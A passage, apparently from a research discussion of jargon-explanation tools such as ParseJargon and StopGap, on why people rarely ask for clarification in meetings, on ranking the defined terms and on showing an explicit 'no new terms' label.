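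People also rarely ask for help in meetings. In a diary study at the company where Song and colleagues tested ParseJargon, employees asked for clarification of 22.2% of the unfamiliar terms from their own field, but only 3.6% of those from other fields. Politeness and differences in rank discouraged them from asking. Clicking in private avoids that social pressure, so people would probably click more often than they ask aloud, but nobody has measured how much more often.

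Ranking the list is another way to reduce the harm from extra terms. If the terms a reader is most likely to need come first, the reader can stop when the definitions are no longer useful. A tool could also show the first few and hide the rest. Ranking works well for an abstract but less well for a talk, where terms come up one at a time. It also requires the model to rank the terms correctly for that reader. Without a threshold for leaving terms out, the list will still include some when the reader needs none defined.

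When a list is empty, the tool should show that it checked and found nothing. The StopGap participant who was waiting for a flashcard could not tell whether the tool had skipped the term as too easy, missed it or stopped working. A small label such as "no new terms" would let a listener rule out a technical failure and go back to the talk. Clickable captions would still let them look up the term if the tool was wrong.
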